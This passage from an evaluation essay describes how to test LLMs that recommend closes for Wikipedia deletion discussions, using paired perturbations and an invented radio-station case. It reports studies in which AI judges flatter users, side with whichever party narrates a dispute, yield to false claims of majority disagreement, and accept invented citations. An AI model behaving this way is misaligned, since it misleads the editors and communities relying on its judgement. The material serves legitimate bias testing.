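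A kappa of 0.64 is hard to interpret without knowing how much closers agree with each other, and they could agree surprisingly little. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, for a kappa of 0.116. Closers have a more structured task and would probably agree more, but the panel's kappa should still appear beside the model's.

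### Confidence, deadlock and lone arguments

The tester should also ask the model for a probability for each outcome. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the verdicts it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. A common way to measure calibration is to sort the verdicts into bands by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight models that, like Jev, return probabilities instead of text. One of them, Solar Decide, gave an average confidence of 90 per cent when choosing the better of two replies to everyday requests, but was right only 67 per cent of the time. A closer who trusted that confidence would skip checks that the case needed.

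Low confidence is different from finding no consensus. A model may be 95 per cent sure that a discussion ended in deadlock, or it may be unable to decide between "keep" and "delete" because it has misunderstood the thread. The tester should therefore count both how many of the panel's deadlocks the model found and how many of the model's "no consensus" answers the panel shared. A model that answers "no consensus" whenever a case is difficult will do well on the first count and badly on the second.

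The prompt must name "no consensus" as an option. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested five LLMs on questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and political controversies. GPT-4o seldom took a neutral position unless the prompt offered one. Even with that option, models that were fairly neutral when answering a question directly usually picked a winner when comparing two answers to it. The models are old, and a tie between two answers differs somewhat from a deadlock among editors. But the result is a good reason to test models on closing discussions, since a model's balanced summary of a discussion may be a poor guide to how it would close it.

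For summaries, a person can list the distinct arguments in each discussion beforehand and check which ones appear, accurately attributed. The invented radio-station discussion has about seven:

- the newspaper feature and the history book are enough;
- newspapers rarely cover rival media;
- the feature came mostly from publicity;
- half a page is too little;
- the reporter also interviewed former staff;
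- editors kept similar articles;
- the later precedent concerned only a relay station.

A summary that leaves out rival media and the relay station covers five of the seven points, or 71 per cent. It covers all four points that several people made but only one of the three that a single person made, so the tester should report the two groups separately.

All three of those lone points came from the keep side, which had more votes, so counting only the losing side's arguments would overlook them. Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' survey, the overlap between people who believed they held a minority view and people whose answers were unusual in content was below 10 per cent. Most models' summaries also represented the people with unusual answers less well than everyone else. People should check the summaries, because LLM judges of summaries agree only weakly with human ratings.

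### Changing one thing at a time

Agreement scores are little help in explaining why a model reached its verdict. To investigate that, a tester can give the model two versions of a case that differ in one detail and compare the verdicts, as Posner and Saran did when they changed only the precedent or the defendant in a war crimes appeal. This paired test also works when nobody knows the right answer. Closers may reasonably disagree over whether the radio station's article should stay, but they can agree that reversing the order of the comments shouldn't change the verdict.

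Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) that models can give different answers to an identical legal question, so the tester has to send every unaltered discussion at least twice. If a model changes 8 of 200 verdicts when it sees the same discussion again and 26 when the comments appear in reverse order, the order accounts for about 18 verdicts, or 9 per cent.

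Lukassen and colleagues call this difference the excess and count it as a bias only if the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is above 5 per cent. In the example, the interval runs from roughly 4 to 14 per cent, so even 200 discussions would leave some doubt.

For the radio station, assume that the model first recommends "no consensus":

| Change to the discussion | What should happen | What a failure would suggest |
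|---|---|---|
| Put the delete comments first | No change | Position affects an argument's weight |
| Swap a newcomer's username with an administrator's | No change | The model treats status as an argument |
| Add three comments that only say editors keep such articles | No change | The model counts votes |
| Have the requester mention wanting the article deleted | No change | The model tries to please the requester |
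| Restore the old clause that counted a broadcasting licence | A move towards "keep" | The model relies on a remembered rule |
| Add an undisputed ten-page chapter on the station by a historian | A move towards "keep" | The model overlooks new evidence |
| Add a recent AfD that deleted a station with its own programmes and similar sources | A move towards "delete" | The model cannot use a relevant precedent |
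| Cite an AfD that never took place | No change, and a warning about the citation | The model accepts citations on trust |

Careless editing can spoil these tests. Replies have to stay under the comments they answer, and each comment should keep its original time, because timing affects how much weight an unanswered objection deserves. Each editor also needs one consistent name, or the discussion may seem to have more participants than it did. If the tester restores the old licence clause, any comment that mentions the tightened wording has to change too. A participant should introduce the new source or precedent, since a closer should not bring in either.

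A relevant change need not always alter the verdict. Precedents aren't binding on Wikipedia, so one more deletion might properly raise the probability of "delete" from 30 to 45 per cent and leave "no consensus" in place. The tester should therefore record the probabilities and read the reasons. If the model relied on the relay-station objection before, its reasons should now reflect that the new precedent doesn't have that weakness.

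A model that answered "no consensus" to everything would pass every test in which the verdict should stay the same. A similar problem arose in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, in which LLM judges read competing arguments of varying quality. GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting seemed among the hardest to sway with better advocacy. But it changed 58 per cent of its verdicts when the two sides swapped places, and 82 per cent when it read only an argument against its earlier conclusion. It probably seemed hard to sway because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

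Similarly, the invented precedent needs a real one beside it, because a model that distrusts every citation would catch the invented one but also wrongly reject the real one. When Lukassen and colleagues attached fake citations to answers, the models that return probabilities tended to become less likely to choose whichever answer had the citation. Their median accuracy rose from 66 to 81 per cent when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41 per cent when it was on the better one.

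Dates need the same precaution. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), LLM judges favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on one set of questions, and its explanations did not mention the dates. A model with this bias would favour the newer radio-station precedent even if the guideline had never changed. Testers can detect the bias by swapping the dates of two precedents decided under the same rule.

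### Order effects in recent models

Evidence from 2026 conflicts on whether order still matters. Lukassen and colleagues had LLMs choose the better of two answers, then choose again with the order swapped. Not counting changes caused by repetition alone, the swap changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's. For five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it changed at most 6%.

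*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports much larger effects. Four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Swapping the order reversed 24 per cent of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts, the lowest rate of the four, and 53 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.1's, the highest.

Suttle and Lillis tested 20 model set-ups on 15 appeals that had divided the real judges. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11 and 18 per cent of the verdicts of the large OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and up to 58 per cent for smaller models. These figures and those for summaries overstate the effect of order somewhat, because they include changes that might have occurred if the same test had simply been repeated.

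The choice of models explains part of the disagreement, but the difficulty of the cases probably explains more. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was better according to the dataset, whereas the appeals had no agreed answer. Among the models that return probabilities, most of the irrelevant changes reversed about 30 per cent of the verdicts given with less than 60 per cent confidence, but only 3 per cent of those given with more than 90 per cent. Contested closes are mostly finely balanced, so a small order effect on easy comparisons is only weak evidence that the effect will be small for them too.

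The order in which a prompt lists several criteria can also bias the scores, as *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found. A tester who supplies the notability guideline, the deletion policy and the rule on exceptions should therefore shuffle those too.

### Deference to a majority

Lukassen and colleagues also added a sentence claiming that between 60 and 90 per cent of people preferred the worse answer. None of the 2026 LLMs showed a bias above the researchers' threshold. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100, but two models that other companies had built from it to return probabilities changed 26 and 27 in 100. A tester should therefore not assume that a specialised version behaves like the original model.

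Challenging a model after its verdict is a better test than making a claim beforehand. *Jagged Judges* tested model judges on deliberately borderline items, in tasks such as classifying harmful prompts and AI-written text. Trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts, but a reply falsely claiming that three independent reviewers all disagreed changed about 27 per cent at once. Other scripted replies ranged from mild doubt to claims of expert authority. Where a correct answer existed, between 56 and 63 per cent of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from it.

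An editor unhappy with a recommended close might well tell the model that three administrators read the discussion differently. The tester should try this with the radio station case, first giving no reason and then giving one, such as a reply about the history book that the model had overlooked. A good model would keep its recommendation until it saw the reply, and then reconsider.

A model's answer can also depend on who is said to hold the majority view. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) attributed unanimous earlier judgements to friends, experts or other LLMs, and found that human experts influenced the models more than other LLMs did. The equivalent test on Wikipedia would attribute the same three opinions first to administrators and then to new accounts.

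### Telling people what they want to hear

One way to measure a model's sycophancy is to present the same dispute from each side. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) used 1,000 disputes from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. Each dispute had one version told by the person the forum had judged not at fault and another told by their opponent. A model contradicted itself if it judged both narrators not at fault.

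DeepSeek did this in 82.3 per cent of pairs through the programming interface that developers use, but in only 43.0 per cent through its public chat page. ChatGPT, by contrast, was 24.2 percentage points worse in the chat window. Most editors would paste a discussion into a chat window, so the chat version is the one to test, even though the programming interface is more convenient.

The same method works for a deletion discussion. The tester sends the same page twice, once with a note from a commenter who wants the article kept and once with a note from a commenter who wants it deleted. If the model recommends "keep" in one case and "delete" in the other, at least one of the notes changed its recommendation. The tester should also send the page without a note to find out which one did.

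A request can have this effect even if the user doesn't state a wish. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' opinions of the same text when it was the user's own and when it wasn't. With the user's own text, the models sometimes softened a negative judgement and more often withheld it. An editor who mentions having written the radio-station article may get a gentler assessment of its sources.

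The bias can also be hidden in how a model frames the dispute. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, describes models that adopted a client's version of events from the start and then used sound legal knowledge to support it. A model weighing the radio-station discussion could likewise cite every rule correctly and still begin from the requester's assumption that the feature was independent. Someone therefore has to check the model's premises as well as its verdict.

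### What a test cannot settle

None of these experiments used a full deletion discussion, with its replies, changes of mind and links to old cases, so the size of each effect on Wikipedia has yet to be measured.

Even a careful panel will split on some cases. If three of five closers record "no consensus" for the radio station and two record "delete", marking "delete" as an error would penalise the model for an answer that two experts gave. A fairer test would accept any outcome that at least two closers chose, report the split, and have the closers grade the model's reasons without knowing who wrote them. This test is more lenient, so a model could favour one side in every borderline case without being marked wrong. Testers can detect this by comparing how often the model and the panel choose each outcome across all the divided cases.

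A panel can also agree on an answer that is outdated or that reflects the habits of a small group of frequent closers. Recruiting people who usually close different kinds of discussion would help. Later models may train on a published test set, so each new model needs to be tested on newer discussions.

Testing a model on saved pages does not affect any real decision. The results could still embarrass named closers, but publishing only combined figures would protect them. Tests that add an invented precedent or a batch of artificial "keep" comments should be run only on saved copies, because in a live discussion they would waste volunteers' time and could get an article wrongly kept or deleted.

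A live trial should begin with a request for comment that sets out which discussions the trial covers, who can read the model's answers and how the community can stop the trial. The organisers could then run the model on open discussions and keep each answer sealed until a human has closed the discussion. Participants would need to know about the trial beforehand, and some may write differently because of it.
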